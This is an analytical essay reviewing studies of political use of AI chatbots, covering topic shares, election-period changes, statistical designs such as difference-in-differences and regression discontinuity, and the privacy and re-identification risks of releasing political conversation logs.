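In WildChat, policy and legislation make up about 18.7% of political conversations and government services about another 18.7%, while elections and voting make up only 4.8%. LMSYS-Chat leans more toward policy, parties and war, and ShareChat toward policy. The figure for elections is low partly because WildChat's conversations come from all over the world and span more than two years, and in most months most people have no election to ask about. Zu suggests that elections also come up less because people can easily find information about them in the news or through a search engine, while more personal tasks often involve benefits, forms and courts.

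Elections are a small subject in WildChat, and even the 4.8% may be too high. Zu also breaks down WildChat by type of country, and elections make up 3.6% or less of political conversations in every group. Those groups can't average 4.8%, so either the conversations missing from the breakdown are about elections much more often, or Zu calculated the two sets of figures differently.

These subjects don't show how much political use is personal. Someone renewing a visa and someone curious about border policy are both asking about immigration. Rutgers University separated the two kinds of use and found that 53% of its panel's political conversations were about the person's own affairs and 43% were about society at large. Zu's nearest measure combines conversations about agencies, welfare, tax and courts with those that involve processing documents or getting help with an agency. It covers roughly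 25% to 32% of WildChat's political conversations, depending on the group of countries. The Rutgers figure may be higher partly because it includes any personal legal matter. WildChat's users had also agreed that their conversations might be published, which would discourage many people from pasting in a letter about their disability benefit.

In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.7 million interactions with the Gemini app, the AI Mode in Google's search engine and the Gemini API. They matched the interactions unrelated to work to activities in the American Time Use Survey, which records how Americans spend their days. Government services and civic obligations made up a share of these interactions almost twenty times as large as their share of people's time.

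A high factor means that dealing with government raises a lot of questions for the time it takes, not that government is a large share of what people ask about. Cooking dinner may take an hour and raise one question, while a benefits form may take twenty minutes and raise five. The sample's dates, April 6 to 19, probably also increased the factor, because American tax returns are due in the middle of that period. In the Claude data that Free Systems analysed, the share of conversations about taxes fell by more than half from April to May.

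Armstrong (2026), in *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, a post on Google's blog, divides these government and civic tasks as follows:

- Licences, fines, fees and taxes: 40.1%
- Civic obligations and participation, such as jury duty, local rules and voting procedures: 26%
- Government services, such as finding the right agency or public record: 16.5%
- Social services, such as disability benefits and public assistance: 15.4%
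- Travel and other tasks: 2%

Armstrong describes the shares as percentages of people, but they are probably shares of usage, as labeled in the accompanying table, since they add up to 100% and one person can have several kinds of task. The categories cover only what people do with government. A question about a war or a party's platform probably falls under another activity, so readers can learn little about public debate from the breakdown.

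Iscenko and colleagues also report that nearly half of medical, legal, financial and government consultations take place outside nine-to-five business hours, and they argue that AI helps people get around the limits of office hours. People do use Gemini when offices are closed, but the figure isn't evidence that they save these questions for the evening. Someone awake sixteen hours a day spends half of their waking time outside business hours on a weekday, and 64% of it over a whole week.

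### What people ask the assistant to do

Zu also assigned a purpose to 248,935 political messages. In 64.7% of them, users sought information or an explanation. In 13.0%, they asked the assistant to write or edit something, and in 11.8%, they asked it to summarise, translate or extract material from an existing document. In 9.4%, they gave an opinion or argued a point. Mobilisation, party work and direct help with agencies or the law together made up just over 1%.

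Zu's figure for direct help with agencies seems far too low, given that over half of the Rutgers panel's political conversations concern people's own affairs. The main reason is probably that Zu's categories overlap. They describe the type of request better than the need behind it. Suppose the woman who lost her disability benefit asks the assistant to summarise the agency's letter, then to explain who is eligible, then to draft an appeal. Her messages could count as document processing, information seeking and writing, even though all three are about getting her benefit back.

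The categories are also broader than their names suggest. In Zu's example of a writing request, the user wants song lyrics about the history of Native Americans during the European conquest, which has little to do with civic paperwork. The example of information seeking, a remark that French orders to leave the country are almost never enforced, reads more like an objection than a question. It may have read more like a question in its original conversation, but people and the labelling model agreed on a message's purpose only 64% of the time, so ambiguous messages are probably common.

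The Economic Index classifies conversations by what Claude produced, not by what the user requested. Nearly half of the conversations about politics led to an explanation, compared with less than a fifth of other conversations. More than 20% led to an analysis or summary, compared with about 5% elsewhere. Only 3% led to advice or a recommendation. In conversations about government filings, however, Claude prepared a document or took an action about half the time.

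These figures support Zu's finding that people mostly use AI to understand politics, but they're weaker evidence of how often people want advice. If a user asks whom to vote for and Claude describes each candidate's positions, the output is an explanation. The 3% therefore measures how often Claude gave advice, and more people may have asked for it.

### A practical intermediary?

Zu argues that AI is more an intermediary that helps people understand and deal with public life than a public square where they state opinions in front of others. To test this, Zu classes messages as practical when people are seeking information, writing or processing documents, and as expressive when they are giving opinions, arguing or mobilising others. Of the political messages, 89.5% are practical and 9.7% are expressive.

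Zu's definition of politics includes forms and official letters, which may guarantee this result. Zu therefore repeated the calculation without messages about government services, without document processing and without direct help with agencies or the law.

| Corpus | Practical, all political messages | Expressive, all political messages | Practical, administrative requests removed | Expressive, administrative requests removed |
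|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 95.0% | 4.2% | 94.5% | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 89.2% | 10.0% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| ShareChat | 74.0% | 25.4% | 73.4% | 26.5% |
| Combined | 89.5% | 9.7% | 88.3% | 11.6% |

The test removed 18% of the messages and barely changed the result, so government services and official documents don't explain why political use looks practical. But many administrative requests remain in the sample. If someone asks how to renew their own visa, a model could label the subject as immigration and the purpose as information seeking, and the test wouldn't remove the message. The test therefore doesn't isolate how people use AI for public debate.

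The result also depends on counting all writing requests as practical. If someone asks an assistant for a speech against a housing development and delivers it at a council meeting, the assistant has helped them express an opinion in public. Moving every writing request into the expressive group would raise that group's share from 9.7% to 22.7%. For the group to reach half, about 42% of the information requests would also have to be mislabeled opinions. The labels are rough, but that many errors of this kind are unlikely.

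Zu's finding that most political messages are practical seems sound, but it may reflect how people use chatbots more than how they approach politics. Chatterji and colleagues classified 49% of all ChatGPT messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Their categories differ from Zu's, but the similar totals suggest that people use chatbots for politics much as they use them for everything else. Private conversations have no audience, so few political speeches were to be expected.

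Zu's more distinctive claim is that people use AI to deal with public institutions. Rutgers and Google both found many requests of this kind when they studied other products with other methods, which is good evidence that people ask for such help. But to be an intermediary, AI must also affect those dealings, and prompts don't show whether it does. Zu suggests that people might otherwise have taken these requests to a search engine, an agency's website, another person or no one. If they would have given up on an appeal, AI is helping them claim something they would have lost, but if they would have asked a caseworker, it may be replacing better help.

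### Why shared conversations look more opinionated

ShareChat's political messages are about six times as likely as WildChat's to be expressive. ShareChat supplies only 3% of the conversations but 20% of the political messages, so including it raises the expressive share of political messages in the combined data from just under 6% to 9.7%.

Part of the gap between the corpora comes from counting messages instead of conversations. Someone who argues with the assistant over ten messages counts ten times as much as someone who asks one question. ShareChat's political conversations average 2.1 political messages, compared with 1.4 in WildChat. When Zu compared whole conversations and adjusted for model type, language, length and subject, ShareChat's political conversations were still 11.8 percentage points more likely to be expressive than WildChat's.

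People may write differently for an audience, or they may mostly share conversations in which they have already taken a side. The second probably explains most of the gap, because people usually create a share link during or after the conversation.

Suppose, for example, that people have 1,000 political conversations in private, and 50 of them (5%) are opinionated. If people share 6% of the opinionated conversations and 1% of the rest, they share 3 opinionated conversations and about 9.5 others. About 24% of the shared conversations would then be opinionated, compared with 5% of all the conversations, even though no one changed how they talked to the assistant. ShareChat is therefore weak evidence that AI is turning into a public square, since people may just be sharing their more opinionated conversations in public forums that already exist.

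### Who asks how to vote?

In the weeks before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations, or about one in fifty of those about elections or voting. More people asked questions that could help them decide for themselves, such as where candidates stood on an issue. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules were even rarer, at about 0.002%. The whole sample was 250,000 conversations, so the 0.01% represents at most about 25 of them and could easily have been somewhat higher or lower in another week.

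A small share of conversations can still include many voters, so Anthropic's figure is consistent with press reports of voters across the country photographing their ballots and asking chatbots to help fill them out. Suppose each user has ten conversations a week in the eight weeks before an election, and one user in a hundred asks once for help choosing. That is one request in 8,000 conversations, or 0.0125%, close to what Anthropic found. If the assistant had ten million users in the country, 100,000 of them would have asked, enough for reporters to find a few.

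Counting conversations also understates how many choices are involved, because a voter who photographs her ballot may ask for help with thirty contests in one conversation. And the sample came from a single week before Election Day, when many people had probably not started filling out their ballots.

What people want also depends on the type of contest. In its review after the election, Anthropic reported that people mostly wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. For judicial races and ballot measures, a much larger share wanted help comparing the choices or settling on one. An average over all contests would hide this difference, especially if most conversations were about prominent races. The review's description also covers people who want help weighing their options but don't want the assistant to choose for them.

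The limited evidence on motives helps explain the difference between contests. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles County voter who photographed her ballot, faced dozens of local contests with what The Philadelphia Inquirer described as "a familiar mix of duty and dread", and turned to Claude "partly on a lark". A reader who commented on Free Systems' analysis described using chatbots for local races and ballot questions that are "totally off the news cycle" for nearly everyone, such as county council elections. Both accounts suggest people who have to make many choices and know little about most of them, rather than people who want a machine to take over their politics. But two accounts, one of them an anonymous comment, aren't enough to establish which motives are typical.

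Voters in a presidential or Senate race have usually heard a good deal about the candidates and know their parties. In many judicial races the ballot doesn't list a party, and the wording of a ballot measure can be hard to follow. People have less information in these contests, so an assistant's answer could influence them more.

### Questions that hide a request for guidance

Some people who ask for information also want guidance. A voter choosing between two judges she has never heard of might ask what each did before joining the bench, then how each has ruled on evictions, then which of them tenants' groups support, and mark her ballot after the third answer. She never asks whom to vote for, so her conversation wouldn't count toward Anthropic's 0.01%. Zu's models would probably label all three messages as information seeking, and the Economic Index would probably label the output as an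 explanation.

An assistant's behaviour may encourage people to ask this way. Claude initially declined to tell Taylor whom to vote for. Users who get this response may learn to ask about the candidates' records instead, even though they still want help choosing. If so, direct requests for voting advice could become rarer even if people rely on AI just as much to decide.

Zu's categories can't measure this because none is specific to voting advice. A direct request for it might count as information seeking or as opinion and argument, which includes "evaluative political discussion". Zu acknowledges that the categories are coarse and that information seeking includes more specific aims, such as fact-checking.

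A man who asks about the income limit for a housing benefit may be writing an essay, or he may be deciding whether to accept extra hours at work. He is asking for information in both cases, but in the second a wrong answer could cost him money. To find such cases, a researcher would have to classify conversations by whether the user faces a decision, as well as by what the user asks the assistant to do. Many conversations would remain unclear, because people often don't say why they are asking.

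## What happens to political questions around an election?

Anthropic found that on Election Day in the 2026 US midterms, politics came up in about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations, and elections or voting in more than 5%. In the one-week sample it published in mid-October, the shares had been 5.75% and 0.51%. The remaining political conversations, on other subjects, made up 5.24% of the earlier sample and a little under 5% of conversations on Election Day, so the entire rise came from conversations about elections or voting.

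The simplest reading is that Americans asked about ten times as many election questions on Election Day as before, on top of everything they were already asking. Out of 1,000 conversations in the earlier sample, about 5 would be about elections, 52 about other politics and 943 about something else. Adding 47 election conversations would bring elections to 52 of 1,047, or 5.0%, and politics as a whole to 104, or 9.9%, which is almost exactly what Anthropic found. The share of other subjects would fall slightly even if people asked about them just as often, so the fall doesn't mean people lost interest in them.

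Many of those questions may have had little to do with choosing a candidate. "Elections or voting" includes questions about where to vote and about who won the Senate. The mix probably shifts as election day approaches and passes, since in many states people who need to know how to register have to ask weeks ahead, while questions about results come after the polls close.

For the previous national election, Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of overall use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential vote. Lawfare quotes a figure of less than 1% of Claude.ai conversations, which is consistent with Anthropic's figures if it covers a longer period than those final weeks.

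Election questions therefore seem to have been about twice as common shortly before the 2024 vote as in the 2026 sample. The real gap may be wider, because the 2024 figure also covers the API, and businesses that build Claude into their own software probably have little reason to ask about elections. The two figures aren't enough to determine what caused the gap. Presidential races attract more attention than midterms, and the 2026 sample may have come from too early in the campaign to catch the final rise. People have also found many other uses for Claude since 2024, which would lower the election share even if each person asked about the election just as often.

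### What the May primaries changed

Other things change around an election, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of a rise the election caused. The primaries, in which voters choose the parties' candidates, are a better test because states hold them on different dates. Free Systems used Anthropic's Economic Index to compare eight of the eleven states that held congressional primaries in May 2026 with 22 states whose primaries came later.

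In the eight states, politics rose from about 0.4% of Claude conversations in April to about 0.5% in May. In the other 22, it barely changed. Free Systems used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the second change from the first:

effect of a primary = (May share − April share, primary states) − (May share − April share, other states)

The rise is about 0.1 percentage points. Free Systems describes it as 25% in one place and 20% in another. The 25% is the simple increase from 0.4% to 0.5%, while the 20% comes from the comparison with the other states. Rounding could explain the difference, since a gain of 0.08 points on a base of 0.4% is 20% and also rounds to 0.1 points.

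The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a war or a new version of Claude. It works only if the two groups of states would have changed by the same amount without the primaries. Nobody can observe that directly, so Free Systems looked at subjects that a primary shouldn't affect. Conversations about geopolitics, personal finance, news writing and news aggregation did not rise in the same way in the eight states.

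Free Systems then repeated the calculation for all 210 topics with enough data. It divided each topic's estimated effect by its uncertainty, which gives a t statistic, so that a noisy topic would not rank high just because its share fluctuates. By this measure, only two topics rose more than politics in the primary states. If politics were no different from the other topics, it would have a 3 in 210 chance (about 1.4%) of ranking in the top three.

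That is good evidence that something political happened in those eight states in May, but it can't show that the primaries were the cause. A scandal involving a governor or a fight over a state budget would also increase political conversations without affecting those about personal finance. With hundreds of states, such events would average out, but with eight, one or two could account for much of the estimate. Another test would be to pick eight of the 30 states at random, treat them as if they had held the primaries, and repeat this thousands of times. If random groups often showed a gain of 0.1 points, the result would be much less convincing.

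The number of states matters more here than the number of conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight states contributes 25,000 conversations a month, of which 100 are political in April and 125 in May. In a single state, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 25. Across all eight, the total rises from 800 to 1,000, nearly five times the standard error of the difference, so sampling error would hardly matter. Local events would be just as much of a problem, because collecting more conversations from the same states doesn't remove their effects.

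The missing states are a smaller concern. Anthropic publishes a figure for a state and topic only when it has enough conversations to be confident that nobody could identify the people behind them. Three of the eleven May states fell short in at least one of the two months, so we can conclude little from the results about places where few people use Claude. The rule could also bias the estimate, because a state with too few political conversations in April but enough in May drops out of the comparison, even though it had the kind of increase that Free Systems was looking for. States that moved in the opposite direction drop out too, but if primaries do raise political use, more states should be dropped for increases than for decreases, which would make the estimate slightly too low.

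Free Systems gives another reason to think the estimate is too low. Google searches for "primary election" were already higher in the May states than in the others in April, and the gap widened in May. If people's questions to Claude followed the same pattern, April already contained some of the effect, and subtracting April removes that part from the estimate. States with June primaries could have caused a similar problem in the comparison group, since their voters may have started asking in May, but leaving them out made no meaningful difference.

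None of this shows how many people asked, because one user can start many conversations on the same topic, as a reader of Free Systems objected. A rise from 0.4% to 0.5% could mean that a quarter more people asked about politics, or that the same people each asked a little more, and we can't tell which from the Economic Index.

### The forecast for November

Free Systems also used the primaries to predict how much political use would rise for the midterms. About 37% of adults in Oregon voted in the May primary, the highest turnout of any state voting that month, and Oregon also had the largest increase in political conversations. Since 40% to 45% of US adults usually vote in midterms, Free Systems reasoned that the whole country might see an increase similar to Oregon's. That would take politics from about 0.5% of Claude conversations to about 0.7%, and from 66th place among topics to 41st,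 roughly level with booking and scheduling.

Free Systems acknowledges that this reasoning is crude. The state with the largest increase usually ranks first partly by chance, so a forecast based on it will tend to be too high. On the other hand, a general election gets far more news coverage than a primary, and people who vote only in general elections may have more to look up. Oregon also votes by mail, which gives people weeks to look things up with the ballot in front of them, so its pattern may not hold in states where most people vote in person.

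The 0.7% forecast is much lower than the Election Day figures of more than 5% and about 10%, but it covers a different category of conversations from either of them. The forecast is for conversations that the Economic Index assigns to the topic "Politics and public record".

The time periods differ as well. The Index reports monthly shares, and one busy day has little effect on a month. If elections made up 5% of conversations on Election Day and 0.5% on each of the other 29 days of November, and the total number of conversations was the same every day, the monthly share would be:

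(5% + 29 × 0.5%) ÷ 30 = 0.65%

An Election Day share of 5% is therefore compatible with a monthly figure close to the forecast. The monthly figure could also be well above the forecast if interest stayed high for several days before and after the election. Free Systems was right that political use would rise in the autumn, but judging how close its forecast was would require the Index's own November figure for the same topic.

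### When the result came in

The midterm and primary figures show how much people asked, but Zu also studied how they wrote, using WildChat conversations from around the 2024 presidential election. Everyone knew the election date in advance, so attention built up for months, and a comparison around Election Day would have mixed the event with its anticipation. The winner was not publicly settled until the Associated Press (AP), which counts votes and declares winners for much of the American news media, called the race for Donald Trump early on November 6. Zu therefore compared conversations from just before and just after the call.

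The method is a regression discontinuity in time. It fits one line to the conversations before the cutoff and another to those after it, then measures the gap between the lines where they meet:

Y = α + τD + β₁r + β₂Dr + ε

Y is the outcome for a conversation, such as whether the user takes a position. The variable r is the time since the call, which is negative before it, and D is 0 before the call and 1 after it. The two β terms let the outcome change over time at different rates before and after the call, τ is the jump in the outcome at the call, and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. Conversations closer to the call get more weight. With a window of 14 days on either side, a conversation one day from the call gets 93% of the maximum weight, and one 13 days away gets 7%.

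Zu runs the same analysis on users outside the United States. They used the same service and could see the same news, so a change in the software or the labelling should affect them too.

| Outcome | Change among US users | Change among users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations that are political | +3.9 points | +1.0 point |
| Share of political conversations in which the user takes a position | +8.5 points | No clear change |
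| Share of political conversations with emotionally charged language | +6.4 points | No clear change |
| Emotional intensity where the user takes a position, from 0 to 3 | +0.55 | No clear change |
| Distance of the position from the political centre | Increase | No clear change |

Zu concludes that the election result drew attention around the world but made political conversations more opinionated and heated only among Americans, for whom it meant winning or losing. Positions on economic questions also appeared to move to the right, but that estimate is unstable when Zu drops the days closest to when the race was called.

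The finding about attention is harder to interpret than the finding about opinions. Zu's introduction says the election result "did not substantially increase" how often Americans used AI for politics, but a jump of 3.9 points is large when politics averages 2.3% of North American conversations in the corpus. Zu also notes that the size of the jump depends on how politics is counted, while the rise in opinions is more stable across definitions and labelling models.

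Americans probably reacted more strongly to the election than people in other countries, but how much more is very uncertain. Zu reports that, in political conversations about subjects other than the election, the share in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points in the United States (standard error 1.2) and by 2.8 points elsewhere (standard error 2.3). The data are compatible with an increase of 7 points abroad. Zu's argument depends on the gap between the two estimates, which is 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 10.8 points if the standard errors are taken at face value.

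### Did people change, or did the conversations?

A change in subject probably explains only a small part of the rise in opinions. Election conversations became more common after the call, rising by 7.5 points as a share of US political conversations and by 9.9 points elsewhere. If people who ask about elections are more opinionated than people who ask about visas, this shift would raise the average even if nobody changed how they write. But the increase would likely be small. For example, if people took a position in 30% of election conversations and 8% of others, a shift of 7.5 points toward elections would add less than two points to the overall rate, compared with the 8.5 that Zu found.

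Zu's estimate for conversations on other subjects is also 8.5 points, which confirms that the growth in election conversations isn't the main explanation. Zu interprets this as evidence that the election result affected how people talked about unrelated issues, such as immigration and welfare. The labels don't fully support that interpretation, because "Parties and politicians" is a separate topic from elections. A user who wrote on November 7 that Trump would ruin the country could easily count as discussing something other than the election.

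The design also doesn't rule out the possibility that the result prompted new, opinionated conversations from people celebrating or complaining, while existing kinds, such as questions about building permits, continued as before. Suppose that before the call, 23 of every 1,000 US conversations were political and users took a position in 8.2% of those, or about 2. These are the averages for North America and for WildChat as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to the days before an election. Adding Zu's estimates gives 62 political conversations after the call, with a position in 16.7% of them, or about 10. Only about 8 of the 39 additional conversations, or 22%, would need to be opinionated to produce the entire rise.

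Either way, the political conversations in the corpus became more opinionated. But showing that an election changes how a given person uses AI would require following the same people before and after the result, which an opt-in panel could do.

### Was it the call?

A regression discontinuity in time can mislead if something else changes at the same moment. If the service had attracted different users on November 6, or the labelling model had become less accurate, the estimates could show a jump unrelated to the election result. Zu finds no jump in the number of conversations, and conversation length, language and choice of model are similar before and after the call. The two labelling models disagree slightly less often after the call, and the main model's average confidence changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

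The results are also similar when Zu changes the window. With 7, 14, 28 or 42 days on either side, position-taking rises by 7.7 to 8.2 points and charged language by 5.9 to 6.8. Both increases remain when Zu leaves out the day or two closest to the call. A burst of overnight reactions is therefore an unlikely explanation, since dropping those days would have removed most of it.

Time of day is a harder problem. The AP made its call before most Americans were awake, and people who use a chatbot at four in the morning may differ from those who use it at nine. If the hour were responsible, similar jumps should appear at the same hour on other days. Zu tried fake cutoffs before the election and found no effect apart from isolated exceptions with no consistent pattern. This is evidence against a time-of-day effect only if the fake cutoffs fall at the same hour as the real one.

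When Zu moves the real cutoff six hours later, the estimates shrink sharply, as they should if the change had already happened. They stay positive when the cutoff is six hours earlier, even though the AP had not yet called the race. Zu's explanation is that people could already see from the returns late on election night where the race was heading. So the study is good evidence of a change around the time Americans learned the result, but it can't link the change specifically to the AP's announcement.

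### Elections in other countries

In Zu's study, political conversations among users outside the United States turned toward the US election at least as much as Americans' did, probably because Americans had been discussing it for months and had less room for a sudden increase. Since the users abroad were reacting to a foreign election, the finding is weak evidence of what they would do during an election in their own country.

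In a British government survey reported by the AI Security Institute, about a third of chatbot users said they had looked for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election. But the survey has no comparable figure for an ordinary month, so it can't show how much the election changed what people asked.

WildChat could help fill this gap, because the period it covers includes national elections in India, Mexico, Britain and Germany. Researchers would need a suitable cutoff for each country. In Britain, it could be the release of the exit poll at 10 p.m., when voting ends, because the poll usually makes the winner clear. The shortage of data is a harder problem. Even for the United States, which contributes more conversations to WildChat than any other country, Zu had too few election conversations per day to estimate precisely how often users took a position in them.

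## How can political queries expose the people who wrote them?

Researchers can connect a question to an election using details such as when and roughly where someone asked it, but the same details can help others work out who asked. Linking supposedly anonymous data to a particular person is called re-identification. It can do serious harm when the queries are political, because they may reveal what someone thinks of the people in power or what help they need from the state.

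### How a conversation leads to a person

The most obvious danger is a direct identifier, such as a name, an email address or the case number on a benefits letter. Software can find and remove many of these, but a combination of ordinary details can also identify someone.

Suppose a veterinary nurse in a town of 12,000 adults asks an assistant to help her write a speech against the council's plan to sell a park. She gives no names, but she mentions that her employer supports the sale and asks whether he could fire her for speaking. Later she asks whether an arrest at a protest would affect her husband's application for residency.

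If the town has 15 veterinary nurses and 40 people who spoke against the sale, and nurses were no more likely to speak than anyone else, the expected number of people in both groups is:

12,000 × (15 ÷ 12,000) × (40 ÷ 12,000) = 0.05

So very likely only one person fits both descriptions. A reader can find the nurse's name by comparing the council's minutes, which list the speakers, with the clinic's website, which lists the staff. Privacy researchers use the term "linkage" for matching a record with outside information about the same person. The reader now also knows about her husband's application, which neither public source mentions, and may infer things she never wrote, such as which party she votes for.

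Publishing only group results doesn't always prevent this, because a group can be small enough to expose everyone in it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A manager who learns that the whole team answered a survey about the company's culture, and that nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5, knows that every member of the team is critical. How small a group must be for its results to cause harm depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that narrowing a finding to twenty people matters much less if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship.

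### The AOL search logs

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that more than 650,000 people had made over three months. AOL intended the file for researchers and had replaced each username with a number. But it left the searches unchanged, and each person kept the same number throughout, so anyone could read one person's searches in order.

Reporters at The New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, using searches that included landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and several people with the surname Arnold. She confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL took down the file of searches within days, but others had already copied it, and it is still available.

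WildChat's public release replaces each internet address with a code, a rough equivalent of AOL's numbers. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), Pham, Sheils and colleagues combined these codes with language and browser settings to group 172,509 conversations under 25,357 apparent users. WildChat's users, unlike AOL's, had agreed to publication, but they may not have expected anyone to reassemble their histories.

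AI has made the reporters' work much easier. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) removed histories from the AOL file in which people had identified themselves, for example by searching for their own name. They then chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and gave them to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose promising histories, the result doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL's users are identifiable. But the agent was searching twenty years later, when many of the web pages that mentioned these people had probably disappeared.

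### What people reveal without stating it

People tell AI assistants a lot about themselves. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected 1.24 million ChatGPT messages from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A model detected personal information in 34.5% of them. A quarter of those messages concerned jobs or education and 11% concerned location, while only 1.5% contained political views. People were far more likely to reveal the kinds of details that would identify the nurse than to state their politics.

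Zaman and Garimella then removed messages in which people described themselves, and had a model guess each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, a combination of precision and recall that equals 1 if there are no mistakes. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It often needed only the first 5% of someone's messages to settle on the right country or gender.

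Political preferences were harder to infer. For 212 of the Indian volunteers, the model scored 0.52 when it guessed their voting preference in the 2024 general election from their ChatGPT history, 0.46 from their Google searches and 0.29 from the YouTube videos they had watched. The 0.52 may overstate what a model can infer from non-political messages. Zaman and Garimella designed their filter to catch statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so it could have left some political opinions in.

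Models do better when they only have to choose between two parties. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether people were Republicans or Democrats, based on what they had written online about subjects other than politics. It scored about 0.69 for users of the site Debate.org and 0.80 for users of Reddit, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. But Lee and colleagues had picked Reddit users whose comments were popular in a Republican or Democratic forum, so these users were unusually committed partisans. Their posts also had an audience, and people may signal their politics less when they ask an assistant for help.

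An assistant can draw wider conclusions about someone's politics from a few stated opinions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users gave their views on a single issue and assistants had to place them on a political scale from 0 to 10. The assistants treated the statements as signs of a general political identity, so someone who objects to one policy could be given a label that implies views on many others.

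### From a text to a name

AI agents can often identify people who have left a lot of information about themselves online. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had never tried to hide, which probably made them easier to find than most.

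Wen and Li tested interviews, which are closer to conversations with an assistant. For *AgentDoxx* (2026), they had a model write 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on a real person who had taken questions from the public on Reddit. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Masking names, places and organisations helped little. In a sample of interviews whose subjects models could identify before masking, 85.3% of the subjects were still identified by at least one model afterwards.

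Wen and Li found a much lower rate in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. They could verify matches for 43 people, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of names to check the matches against. Still, the gap between 3.4% and 48% suggests that most people are harder to identify than those who have posted a lot about their lives online.

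At the lower rate, releasing 100,000 political conversations would expose 3,400 people. A short question about a tax form gives an attacker less information than an interview about someone's job, so the rate for political queries could well be lower still. The rate could be much higher for people who describe a local dispute or paste in a letter.

### Leaks, lawsuits and warrants

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations began appearing in Google's search results. Users had created share links and ticked a box that let search engines find the conversations, some apparently without realising what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option, but this did not remove copies that others had already made, such as the archived conversations in ShareChat.

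Courts can also order a company to hand over the conversations of people who have nothing to do with a case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

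OpenAI then tried to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, given that it would remove identifying details and a protective order restricted use of the data. A district judge upheld her orders on January 5, 2026 (National Law Review, 2026), and OpenAI complied. If 3.3% of the sample is political, as in WildChat, it contains about 660,000 political conversations.

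The demands continued in March 2026, when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI had also allegedly redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that they were unusable, according to a Ukrainian report by Dmytro Syzov (2026). Researchers face the same trade-off, because removing enough detail to protect people can also remove what makes the data worth studying. In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

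Governments can ask an AI company what a named person wrote, or who wrote a particular text. US investigators made the second kind of request in 2025, when they obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on the user behind particular prompts. Removing names from a published dataset offers little protection against such a request, because the company still has the originals and someone could use a published conversation to ask for the matching account.

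### What the law protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these stricter rules for sensitive data also cover information from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. The case concerned the names of officials' partners, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, the nurse's conversation could count as political data even though she never mentions a party. If a company can't separate the sensitive data in a dataset from the rest, the stricter rules cover the whole dataset.

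Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, so researchers can use and share them much more freely. The EDPB proposes three tests:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect the data to another dataset about the same person, as McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises it.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

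The nurse's conversation fails all three tests, because her job and the dispute single her out, the council's minutes connect her to a name, and the text reveals her opinions and her husband's situation. The third test still allows researchers to learn about people in general. Suppose a study finds that most nurses oppose selling public parks, and someone concludes that a particular nurse probably does too. The EDPB suggests removing her record and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the conclusion depends on what the study found about nurses in general rather than on her data, and her privacy is intact.

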